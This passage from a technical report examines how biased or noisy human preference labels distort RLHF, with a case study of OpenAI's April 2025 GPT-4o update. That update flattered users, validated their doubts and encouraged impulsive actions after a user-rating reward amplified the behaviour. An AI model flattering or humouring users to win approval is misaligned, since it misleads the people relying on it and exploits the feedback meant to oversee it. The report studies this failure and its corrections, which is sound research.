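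Annotators can also share a bias. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) cite an analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which found that human preference data tended to favour responses that matched the user's views. They suggest that stressful working conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction, though they have not measured this. If stress raised every annotator's chance of preferring a reassuring but worse answer from 45% to 55%, hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not correct the bias.

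In PluriHarms, people's ratings varied most for requests of intermediate to fairly high harm. Errors on such close calls are the hardest to repair, and no method could undo them in simulations by Luo and colleagues. When only clear pairs had flipped labels, a version of RW-DPO set to reverse labels corrected 27% to 85% of the flips, depending on how clear the pairs were, and almost all its reversals were correct. A wrong label on a close call usually does less damage, as the control tasks showed, but only if the errors do not all favour the same feature.

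### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented deployed case involves ratings of single responses. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift.

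A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the existing rewards put a candid answer 0.4 ahead of a flattering one, but 80% of users approve of the flattering answer and 60% of the candid one. If the ratings have weight w, the candid answer's total lead is

0.4 − 0.2w,

so training favours flattery once w exceeds 2. Random mistakes in the ratings would work against this. With a signal factor J of 0.5, the flattering answer's advantage in ratings would halve, and w would have to exceed 4. Random noise therefore cannot explain a new taste for flattery, whereas a consistent lean in the ratings can.

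OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for flattery and released the update. User trials were a poor safeguard because they relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded.

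This case does not show how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI published no training run with the other changes but without the ratings. Comparing the update with the previous version of GPT-4o does not isolate the effect of the ratings, because that version lacked the other changes too.

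It is also unclear what the correct labels would have been. A user who gave a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have been accurately reporting that they liked it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On that account, the ratings accurately measured users' immediate reactions, which were the wrong thing to measure. The GPT-4o update is therefore stronger evidence that biased feedback can get past a large developer's checks than that mislabelled data made a policy worse by any particular amount.

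### Which corrections this supports

Real preference data seem to contain more than one kind of error. Some labels, such as the scores for "Hello", are close to random. Others probably depend on length, style, agreement with the user or the difficulty of the pair. Of the three types of corruption, the pair-dependent type is therefore the closest match for errors that could change what a policy learns. None of this evidence concerns deliberate attacks, so it can't help in choosing the number of flips K that a defence such as Trim-K should allow for.

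A correction that assumes a single flip rate works only for the random part of the label errors. In the dataset where 5% of labels are wrong on most pairs and 55% on the rest, the average flip rate is 15%. If the better response truly wins 88% of the time, Robust DPO with that average rate would fit a win rate of 99% on the pairs with 5% errors, which is too high. On the pairs with 55% errors, it would move the win rate from 46% to 45%, slightly further from the true 88%.

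FA-DPO can represent the difference between the groups if its features capture it. To choose those features, a developer needs some labels they trust more than the originals. Careful judges could recheck 1,000 random pairs, of which about 200 would come from the worse group. The standard error of that group's flip rate would then be about 3.5 percentage points, which is easily small enough to distinguish 55% from 5%. The recheck would reveal this difference only if the developer thought to compare those groups.

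Repeating questions is a cheaper way to check for carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. This identifies annotators who answer at random, but not those who make the same mistake every time.

Weakening the update makes more sense for contested pairs than reversing the label. PLC-DPO has a category for uninformative pairs, but it did not reliably detect flipped labels on hard pairs. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict a range of scores for each response, which made the models better at distinguishing contested pairs from settled ones.

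As with the trap questions, no method that uses only the labels can correct a bias that most annotators share. In response to the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and allowed concerns about a model's behaviour to block a launch even when user trials look good.
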